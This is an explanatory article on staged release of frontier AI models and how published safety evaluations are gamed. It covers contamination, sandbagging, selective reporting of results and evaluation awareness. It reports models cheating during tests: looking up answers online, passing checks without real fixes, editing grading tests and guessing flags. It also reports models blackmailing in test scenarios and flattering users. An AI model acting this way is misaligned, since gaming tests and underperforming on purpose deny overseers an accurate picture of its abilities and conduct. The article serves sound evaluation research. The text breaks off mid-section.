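# Staged release of frontier AI models and the gaming of published safety evaluations

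## What gets released, what gets published, and who sees it first

Companies that build the most capable AI models generally test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release, and publish an account of the results. Outside organisations also run their own tests. Both often publish the tests along with the scores so that others can check and reuse the work. But anyone preparing a model can also read the published tests, and the model may then score better without being any safer. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively wider groups, deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. This is an older practice that began in response to a different concern, and it is unclear whether it makes the tests more reliable.

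### The model, and how people reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and summarise a contract. This definition is hard to put into a statute because the most capable models keep changing, so California's legislators used a measure of computation instead. According to the National Law Review, their law applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do, which the tests are meant to show.

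Training produces a model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and retrain the model, so the main choice in any release is whether to share them.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through a chat application or through an API, which lets other software send them. The developer can log requests, cap their number, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples and stresses that such a release is irreversible. Even if a website removes the weights, nobody can recall the copies already on other people's machines. Users can also remove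 safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the fix. Much of the case for releasing weights is that researchers without large budgets can examine and adapt the model.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves as intended, or has safeguards that hold. Most have the same four parts, which can be seen in a capture-the-flag exercise, a format from cybersecurity training. An evaluator builds an isolated practice network with a deliberate weakness, hides a string of characters on one of the machines, and instructs the model to find the string. This task is one item, and a full test has many. The hidden string is the answer key. The scoring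 rule is a short program that compares the model's submission with the key (for an essay question, it might be a marking guide that a person or a second model applies). The test environment is the practice network and the software tools the model may use.

A tester can publish any one of the four and hold back the others, and they fail in different ways. Contamination occurs when information about a test's answers reaches the model by a route other than the ability being tested. For example, if somebody posts a solution online and it ends up in the model's training data, the score reflects memory. In grader gaming, the model tricks the scoring program into recording a success without obtaining the answer. Gaming in general means changing an evaluation's result without a matching change in the property the evaluation exists to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. A company's score is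 equally unreliable whether its web crawler collected an answer key by accident or the company trained on the key deliberately.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the evaluator's use of prompts, tools and computing power to draw out what a model can do. A capable model gets a low score if the evaluator makes little effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, points out that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. It calls for every evaluation report to document the version of the system, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Documenting these details is good scientific practice, but it also gives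 readers roughly what they would need to prepare a model for the test.

Safety evaluations come in three kinds, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for a malicious user, or by itself, if nothing prevented it. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The Singapore document cites a finding that frontier models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols.

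A behaviour evaluation, which many researchers call an alignment evaluation, measures what a model tends to do when it has several options, such as whether it deceives or flatters. These evaluations can miss a lot. In April 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

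A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around a model work when someone tries to get past them. These protections include refusals that developers train into the model and filters on its inputs and outputs. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the protections of 19 AI systems already in use.

A model that refuses to help with a pathogen passes a safeguard evaluation, but on a capability evaluation the refusal is closer to missing data, since a user who removes the safeguard may still get the help. Some evaluators therefore measure capability on "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the trained refusals. Developers hope for low scores on dangerous capability and high scores on behaviour and safeguards, so sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, mainly threatens capability results. Behaviour results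 are more vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, or apparent recognition, that it is being tested. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output referred so often to the possibility of a test that Apollo did not consider its own results reliable evidence of alignment.

When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests in a system card. System cards grew out of shorter documents that described a model or a dataset, and an early one accompanied OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. California now requires a similar document, called a transparency report. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the report must cover the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of assessments of catastrophic risk. Readers of these documents learn the results and something of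 the method, but a developer can publish a long system card without disclosing the test items or the answer key.

### Two schedules

Anyone planning a release therefore has to set two timetables, one for widening access to the model and one for widening access to the evaluation (its items, answer key, scoring rule, environment and results). The same four audiences appear on both.

The developer is the first. The second is the assurance provider, an outside body, public or private, that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims; where its staff work inside the developer during training and internal use, it is an embedded assessor. Vetted users are customers or researchers whom the developer has checked and let in early. Everyone else is the public. A typical arrangement looks like this:

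| Audience | Access to the model | Access to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, from the start of training | Its own tests in full; for an outsider's secret test, perhaps only the score |
| Assurance provider | Before release, through an API or from inside the company | Its own tests in full; for the developer's tests, whatever the developer shares |
| Vetted users | Before general release, usually hosted | Whatever the testers have published so far |
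| Public | Last: hosted access or downloadable weights | The results in the system card; sometimes the items, answer key and scoring code |

The developer always comes first in the middle column because it made the model, but it may come last in the right-hand column. A held-out test is a set of items that a tester keeps from the developer and the public so that nobody can fit a model to them. The assurance provider sees the whole test, while the developer may never see any of the questions.

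The schedule for releasing a model does not determine when its safety evaluations are published, or vice versa. A company can put a model's weights online while an outside tester keeps its questions private, and a company that never releases its model can still publish its whole test suite. Releasing a model gradually to protect the public does not protect an evaluation whose questions are already online.

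### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

Staged release in AI dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI instead released a version with 117 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. It called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, but argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

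OpenAI did not initially plan to release the model in stages. MIT Technology Review reported that it revised its position in May, when it published a second version with 345 million parameters and adopted the term "staged release". OpenAI explained that the intervals were meant to let people study the models, discuss their implications for society and look at the effects of each step before the next. In deciding on the May release, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others were likely to replicate the work, and the evidence of real-world use. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November, bringing the total to four sizes in nine months.

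Some outsiders saw the full model much earlier. By August, OpenAI had arranged for four research organisations to analyse the unreleased version. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked at whether software could detect the model's output. These trusted parties had early access to explore what the model might do in the world, not to verify a safety claim by the company.

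A Cornell survey informed OpenAI's decision to release the largest version of GPT-2. People rated the credibility of the medium model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the next size up at 6.72 and the largest at 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to go ahead, and added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

It is hard to say how much credit staging deserves for that. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Other organisations released larger models than GPT-2 that autumn, so by then the delay can have prevented very little. OpenAI kept to its timetable partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

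The episode raised the problem of published tests once, when OpenAI released a detector alongside the full model. The detector caught about 95% of the text the model generated, and OpenAI noted that people who had the detector would find it easier to evade. It published the detector anyway, to help research on detection. Although a detector is not a safety evaluation in the sense above, publishing one involves the same tradeoff, since it lets others build on the tool but also helps them learn to evade it.

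GPT-2's stages were four different models, each with downloadable weights, so no stage could be undone. Later practice has tended to widen the audience for a single model, which is how Bengio and colleagues describe staged release in the international safety report. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access first and planning to release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

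That case comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which is still a useful map of the options. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, arranged them in six levels from fully closed to fully open:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access through the developer's own interface;
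- access through an API;
- downloadable, where users get the weights but not every other component;
- fully open, with the training data and code as well.

As a system moves down this list, outsiders can audit and study it more thoroughly, and the developer has less control over misuse. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it is a way of moving between levels rather than a level itself. The later table of release options in the international safety report leaves it out.

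Solaiman also asked what a developer releases besides the model, and counted evaluation results among the materials that help outsiders analyse risk. She cited intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons to withhold such materials, but not the danger that someone might use them to raise a score. She described the intervals between stages as time to monitor malicious actors and research potential harms. So staged release, from GPT-2 onwards, was designed to limit misuse of the model, not to prevent the gaming of tests.

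Staged release might still help reduce the gaming of published safety evaluations, but a policy that relies on it needs answers to three questions. Why does publishing an evaluation invite gaming, and which parts of the evaluation make gaming possible? Do delay and trusted testers reduce the problem, and if so, should the delay apply to the model or the evaluation? How does openness affect the safety tools that people outside the large companies build, given that some of these tools can't work without a model's weights?

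## How developers can fit a model to a published evaluation

A developer can fit a model to a published evaluation both during and after training. During training, information about the test can shape the model's weights. Keeping the questions secret can limit this, but after training the developer still decides how to run the test, how many times to run it, and which results to report.

### How a test gets into the training data

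*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the ways that benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models, become contaminated. Its categories are finer than the usual picture of an answer key left on the web, and are based on the precaution that each kind of contamination gets past. Four kinds occur during training, and a fifth covers answers a model finds while taking the test.

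In direct contamination, the test items themselves end up in the training data. Developers can search the data for wording that matches the test, but this search misses reworded items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with only 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4's performance after training on reworded test items. Keeping the items private solves this problem, because a crawler can't collect questions that nobody has posted.

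In derivative contamination, the test never leaks, but its source documents are already in the training data. Suppose a team uses published case reports to write a private test in clinical genomics. A model trained on those reports can recall which gene went with which symptoms instead of working it out. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the reports were public before the test existed. Angulo and colleagues consider the problem endemic in expert fields, including cybersecurity, where somebody has to document the right answer before a tester can use it. Tests of dangerous capability draw heavily on such fields. A tester can reduce the problem by writing questions that no single source answers.

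Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome it is asked to predict. For example, a tester might give a model the evidence available in some past year and ask it to predict which gene causes a disease. Even if the question is new and secret, the answer is already in the training data if that data extends past the year of the discovery. Testers can avoid this by asking only about questions that were still unresolved when training ended. However, outsiders have to rely on the developer for that date, and later rounds of training make it less definite.

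In distributional contamination, the model has learned the pattern of the test items. Models that do well on newly written mathematical word problems with a familiar template often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. A tester can look for this by making changes that shouldn't matter and reporting how far the score falls.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines tests of guards, programs that approve or block an AI agent's actions. It describes test records that contain more than the action itself, such as tool names and tags showing where a piece of text came from. One of its checks is whether a deliberately crude rule can predict the released labels from these cues. If it can, a guard might score well on new items from the same source without judging risk at all. A predictable label doesn't prove that a test is faulty,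 though, because the cues are sometimes legitimate. For example, a tag that marks text as untrusted does bear on whether an action is dangerous.

Experimental evidence also suggests that developers can raise a model's score on a test by training it on similar prompts. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data, keeping the total training budget fixed. They then measured how often each version beat a comparison model on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. The training brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

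Readers of published results can rarely tell which of these problems a developer has dealt with. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports. They found that 5% fully reported a control for direct contamination, 8% for temporal contamination, 8% for distributional contamination, and none for derivative contamination. None of the 12 system cards fully reported a control for any of the four kinds.

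These figures are rough because the two coders often disagreed and a system card that covers dozens of tests has little room for the details of each. A developer may also have applied a control without mentioning it. Still, readers of a system card usually have to treat contamination as unknown.

### When a low score is the good result

Most research on contamination concerns capability benchmarks, where developers want high scores. On tests of dangerous capability, where they want low scores, accidentally leaked answers raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. However, a model that has seen a test of its behaviour or safeguards is likely to look safer.

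| Kind of evaluation | Result the developer hopes for | How to get it without a safer model | Likely effect of an accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Low score | Weak elicitation, refusals, narrow training against the tested topic | Model looks more dangerous |
| Behaviour | Good conduct | Training on scenarios close to the test | Model looks better behaved |
| Safeguards | Few successful attacks | Blocking only the published attacks | Safeguards look stronger |

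*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes a test's stated criterion, which is what a model must do to pass, from its intended criterion, which is what the test exists to measure. A model that sandbags on a capability test meets the stated criterion (a score low enough for approval) but defeats the intended one (an accurate measurement). Ferrara compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions while they ran. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

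The easiest way to get a low capability score is weak elicitation. A developer can allow the model one attempt, give it few tools and a small computing budget, and then report that it couldn't do the task. Angulo and colleagues point out that such a result reflects the limits of the set-up and may be poor evidence of what the model can do. Only 13% of the documents they reviewed fully reported the elicitation budget, and none of the system cards did. Weak elicitation can be an honest mistake. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

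Refusals have the same effect. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards in place. The model card said that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on data of their choice, which Bowen and colleagues thought made the safeguards trivial to remove.

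Narrow training takes more work. If a public test of chemical-weapons knowledge covers a particular set of facts, a developer could train the model to get those facts wrong without changing its answers about related facts. The score would fall, but the model would still be almost as useful to a malicious user.

### When training on the subject is real improvement

Developers should be allowed to train on what a test reveals. A company that finds its model blackmailing people should train it to stop. The training is real improvement rather than gaming if the model also behaves better in situations that involve the same property but don't resemble the test.

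Anthropic's published test, *Agentic misalignment*, places models in scenarios where they can reach their goals only by doing harm, and many models chose harm. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes the company's later attempts to fix this. Training on prompts very similar to the test significantly reduced the rate of blackmail but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment held out from the training.

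Other training carried over much better. Anthropic trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This material improved the model's alignment even though it looked nothing like the tests. In a more technical account, Anthropic reports that nearly all of its earlier harmlessness training was chat without software tools. When it added tool definitions to the same conversations and varied the instructions, misaligned behaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

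Someone who saw only the blackmail score could not have told these methods apart. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. The perfect scores are weak evidence by themselves, but the models also kept improving on other behaviours in Anthropic's wider assessment, which is better evidence. Anthropic designed that assessment and ran it on its own models, so an outsider would still want an independent version.

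A developer can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by removing the whole subject from the training data. The lower score then reflects a safer model, because even a user who strips out the refusals gets little help. Training the model to fail only the published questions also lowers the score, but that user can still get answers to other questions on the subject.

Models can also refuse too much. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic criticised tests that only count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on such a test, but someone in distress may need an empathetic reply and directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers, so that a model that refuses everything would score poorly.

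### Choosing which result to report

A developer can also get a misleading result without changing the model, by running the evaluation several times in different ways and publishing the result it likes best.

The best evidence on choosing among versions of a model comes from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

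Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Each score is the model's true skill plus some luck, since a different set of users would have voted differently. The top score tends to belong to a version that was lucky. In symbols, if a developer tests N versions of equal skill and the scores are ŝ₁ to ŝ_N, then

E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N)] > E[ŝ₁]

whenever N is at least 2 and luck plays any part. The gap grows with N.

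Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error for the identical copies were around 20 points each, so their 17-point gap is unremarkable, even though it put them several places apart. Several authors, including the lead author, work at Cohere, which competes on the site. The team ran only these two comparisons and did not measure how much Meta gained from its 27 versions.

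Ferrara recounts that Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second, but released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. LMArena, which runs the site, said that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as expected. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but the statistics are the same when a developer wants a low score. Suppose that a model's true success rate on a certain kind of cyberattack task is 22%. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the measured rate reaches 20%, and the test has 100 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

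√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

A single run has about a 72% chance of setting off the alarm. Now suppose that the developer tries five set-ups with different prompts and tools. All five are equally good, their errors are independent, and the developer reports the lowest result. The lowest of five such results falls, on average, about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate:

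22 − 1.16 × 4.1 ≈ 17%.

If each of five results has a 72% chance of reaching the 20% threshold, the chance that all five reach it is only about 0.72⁵, or 19%. About four times out of five, the developer has at least one result below the threshold and can avoid triggering the alarm by publishing that one. The model hasn't changed, and the published number comes from a real run.

Assuming independence exaggerates how low the lowest result is likely to be, because the errors of five set-ups that face the same 100 tasks will be partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected lowest result is about 18.6%, still under the 20% threshold. The correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.8 for it to reach 20%. If the developer instead reported the average of five independent runs, the expected result would be 22%, with a standard error of only 1.9 points.

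Developers can easily fit a model to a published evaluation while only half aware that they are doing it. An engineer who gets an alarming result may spend a week looking for a bug in the set-up, but accept a reassuring result without checking. Publishing the whole test makes this even easier, because developers can then run it as often as they like.

A developer can also choose whether to report results from before or after it adds safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the main companies' practices in early 2025, some of which may have changed since. OpenAI reported both sets of results for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining how low, and published no comparable results for the version with safeguards. Google published results for the version with safeguards but no comparable results for one without them. Meta's one sentence about Llama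 3.1 didn't make clear which version it had tested, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its V3 model.

A small case study shows how much an evaluation can miss if it measures only a model's knowledge or only its refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work by Bowen and colleagues, reports testing four models on WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. The team then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%.

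The o1 model looks like GPT-4o if judged only on knowledge and like Gemini if judged only on refusals, so readers need both scores to distinguish it from the other two. Compared with Gemini, o1 would give far more help to anyone who got past its safeguards or stole its weights. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used the knowledge scores as a stand-in for how much help those versions would give.

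### The economic case for hiding the questions

Testers who hide their questions usually say they want to prevent memorisation. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) takes a more general argument about incentives from two areas of theory.

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored can adapt to them. If a lender scored applicants higher for having several bank accounts, applicants would open more accounts without becoming any better at repaying loans. In the AI version, the tester first sets a rule f that gives a model x a score f(x). The developer then learns what it can about f and changes x, with some effort, to get a better reward. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The more the developer knows about f, the more precisely it can target the change that raises the score with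 the least effort.

Truong and colleagues cite a result by Braverman and Garg, who measured a scoring rule by its accuracy minus what people spend adapting to it, and showed that the best rule must include some randomness. A hidden test with changing questions provides this randomness, but only as long as the developer can't see the questions. The same model might get different questions next time, so the developer has little reason to train it on particular ones.

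The second area, contract theory, concerns how to reward someone whose work you can only partly observe. Suppose a safety grade combines honesty with resistance to misuse. If the tester announces weights of 80% and 20%, a developer may put nearly all its effort into honesty. But if the tester says it will choose at random between 80/20 and 20/80, a cautious developer will work on both. Ederer, Holden and Meyer showed that such randomisation can work better than the best fully transparent scheme when the developer is risk-averse and knows better than the tester which measures it finds easy.

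Bernheim and Whinston found that when a contract can't cover some aspects of performance because nobody can verify them, it is often best to leave other aspects open too. Similarly, a tester might announce that it will grade models on safety without committing to the threshold for an A.

All of this assumes that the developer cares about the score, which is less obvious for safety tests than for leaderboards. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) draws on interviews with people who build safety benchmarks. One of them saw no clear consequence of a bad score and thought that companies often used such benchmarks for publicity. The interviews also indicated that companies run their own safety evaluations without published benchmarks. A developer that faces no consequences for a bad score has little reason to game the test beyond good publicity. The incentive is much stronger when a score can delay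 a release or trigger a legal duty.

The argument also assumes that a hidden test stays secret. If the test never changes, developers can learn about it by submitting many models and comparing scores, and those who pool their results will learn more. The argument further assumes that developers respond to a known test mainly by gaming it. If they fix the underlying problem instead, publishing the test works better, because they can see what to fix.

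Secrecy can make a test less accurate. Truong and colleagues cite work by Ghalme and others on the "price of opacity", which can arise when the designer of a scoring rule doesn't know what the people being scored believe about it. A developer that guesses wrong about a secret safety test might spend months training away something harmless. Truong and colleagues still favour hiding the test content, but would publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

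The argument for keeping test questions secret fits some safety tests better than others. It mostly concerns tests of behaviour and safeguards, where a developer wants a high score and needs to know something about the questions to get one without improving the model. On a test of dangerous capability, a developer can lower the score on questions it has never seen, by making little effort to elicit the capability or by leaving the model's refusals in place. Hiding the questions prevents neither, so for these tests it matters more who runs the evaluation and whether they have to report every run.

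### How much deliberate gaming there is

Accidental contamination is probably common, though most of the evidence concerns capability benchmarks. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but the contrast is hard to explain without memorisation. The evidence is thinner for safety tests. Kumari reports that Anthropic warned in its November paper that a model could score well by recognising questions from its training data, but the warning doesn't show how often this happens.

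Deliberate gaming is well documented outside AI, and the Volkswagen emissions case is the classic example. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reviews past cases in which AI made an evaluation uninformative, and concludes that the impulse to deceive has mostly come from people so far. It reports no known case in which the impulse came from the AI and the failed test led to significant harm. In AI development, the closest parallel to Volkswagen is Meta's use of Chatbot Arena, but the site had allowed the private testing, and a place on a popularity ranking was at stake.

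There is almost no public evidence that a frontier developer has deliberately fitted a model to a published safety test to hide a danger. Anthropic did train a model on prompts close to its own blackmail test, but it published the experiment and reported that the method fell short. Ferrara cites research showing that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous capability while staying competent at other things, but this is not evidence that any company has used the technique. The gaps that Bowen and colleagues found in company reports could reflect concealment, haste, or the lack of any rule requiring more.

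This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. A company that weakened its tests on purpose and one that was careless would both publish a low score with few details. Laboratory results could not have exposed Volkswagen's software, which came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of cars on the road. A rule that punished only deliberate gaming would be very hard to enforce using current system cards, whereas a rule requiring developers to report every run and set-up would apply whatever their motives.

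## How a model can exploit published material during a test

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which it can use over many steps. Testers have to provide such tools to find out whether a model can break into a network or repair software, but the same tools may let the model look up the answer. Neither keeping the test out of the training data nor writing the questions after training has ended prevents this.

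### Answers found while the test is running

Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination, the fifth kind in their classification. The answer may be in the test environment, for example in a file the tester forgot to delete, or on the open web. In the most serious cases, the model gets it by breaking out of its isolated environment. Grader gaming is a separate fault and needs a different remedy, because the model does not obtain the answer.

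In principle, a tester can assess training contamination once, when releasing the test. Acquired contamination depends on which model took the test, with which tools, and on what day. A test that gives a sound score with network access off can give a meaningless one with it on. The test's developers therefore can't vouch for scores that others obtain later, so whoever publishes a score has to state what the model could reach during that run and whether anyone reviewed the transcript, the step-by-step record of what it did. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to look for answers as a control, because it relies on the model being tested to obey. Of the 21 documents in their review where the model had some way to acquire answers, only one, a third-party report, fully described the controls.

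The effect on scores can be large or negligible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web and write up what they find, using six public sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, their main agent opened pages that gave away the answer to about a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% of the time just after. (The first figure is somewhat low because the team counted an agent that hadn't answered yet as wrong.)

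Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers can't have added much. The questions were old and public, and the model may have learned some of the answers in training.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, but that estimate is shaky. The main agent scored 24.8% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and 20.8% on the 77 of them for which its searches found no pages linked to a benchmark. The estimate matches that gap, but the two groups may differ in difficulty. The team's detectors found an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most two percentage points.

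Limiting an agent to reputable sources helps prevent leakage only if the test questions were not drawn from those sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the same 100 exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

Testers can't disconnect the network when they want to measure how well a model searches. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, after improving its method of detecting cheating. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new method flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run where several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved eight, so its overall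 score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made the same correction for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of its 11 flagged problems on the second attempt.

A model that looks up an answer might have been able to solve the problem without it. Testers will therefore underestimate some models if they count every such run as a failure, and overestimate others if they count every one as a success. They can find out whether a model is able to solve the problem itself only by running the test again without the leaked answer.

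### Successful cheating in US government tests

The best public breakdown of how models cheat on security tests comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described how the centre had used a tool built on a language model to search its old test transcripts for cheating. People then checked each success the tool flagged.

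CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has implemented it. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that whether a model cheated depends on what the evaluator intended, because the purpose is to find out whether the score is valid. A model can therefore cheat even if it broke no stated rule and couldn't have known that it was doing something wrong.

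CAISI's examples came from three tests. Cybench contains capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, it tries to exploit known security flaws. CAISI used an internal version of CVE-Bench that combined some of the public tasks with private ones.

| Test | What the model did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) | Did it need published material? |
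|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% | Yes, write-ups of the original competitions |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the software | 0.1% | Yes, the project's own public code |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% | No |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Produced the effect that the scorer looked for without using the intended flaw | 4.8% | No |

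The models that looked up answers used material that had been published independently of the benchmark. Competitors had posted solutions to the Cybench tasks after the original contests, and the software's maintainers had released later versions that fixed the bugs. Keeping the benchmark's questions private would not have taken those pages offline. Secrecy would have prevented the lookups only if the tasks had been new.

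The rate was by far the highest on the test that CAISI hadn't published. Several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks, which suggests that the problem lay more in those tasks than in any one model's behavior. Publication also helped to fix the tasks. The public CVE-Bench's developers released a new version and described the loopholes they had closed, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes.

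Most of these rates are low, but they combine results from strong and weak models. On Cybench, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by searching online, o3 once and GPT-5 three times. The older and less capable models contributed many runs and no successes, so the average is a poor guide to what a later model would do. CAISI also used logs it had collected for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied from test to test.

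Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests used to grade their code, but this didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

Successful cheating on a dangerous-capability test, like an accidental leak, makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This error is less worrying than missing a real danger, but it can still be large. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), this fell to about six hours once METR stopped counting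 successes that came from exploiting the task or the scorer. A regulator with an eight-hour threshold would have reached opposite conclusions from the two figures.

### How often models try

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of attempts to cheat, rather than successes, in capture-the-flag tests. The analysis defines cheating as trying to reach the goal through a shortcut that the task shouldn't allow, using an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The definition doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

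AISI used a second language model as a monitor that read the whole record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning where AISI had access to it, and labelled individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found to estimate how often it missed cheating. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

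AISI ran each of the five models 475 times, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with at least one detected attempt:

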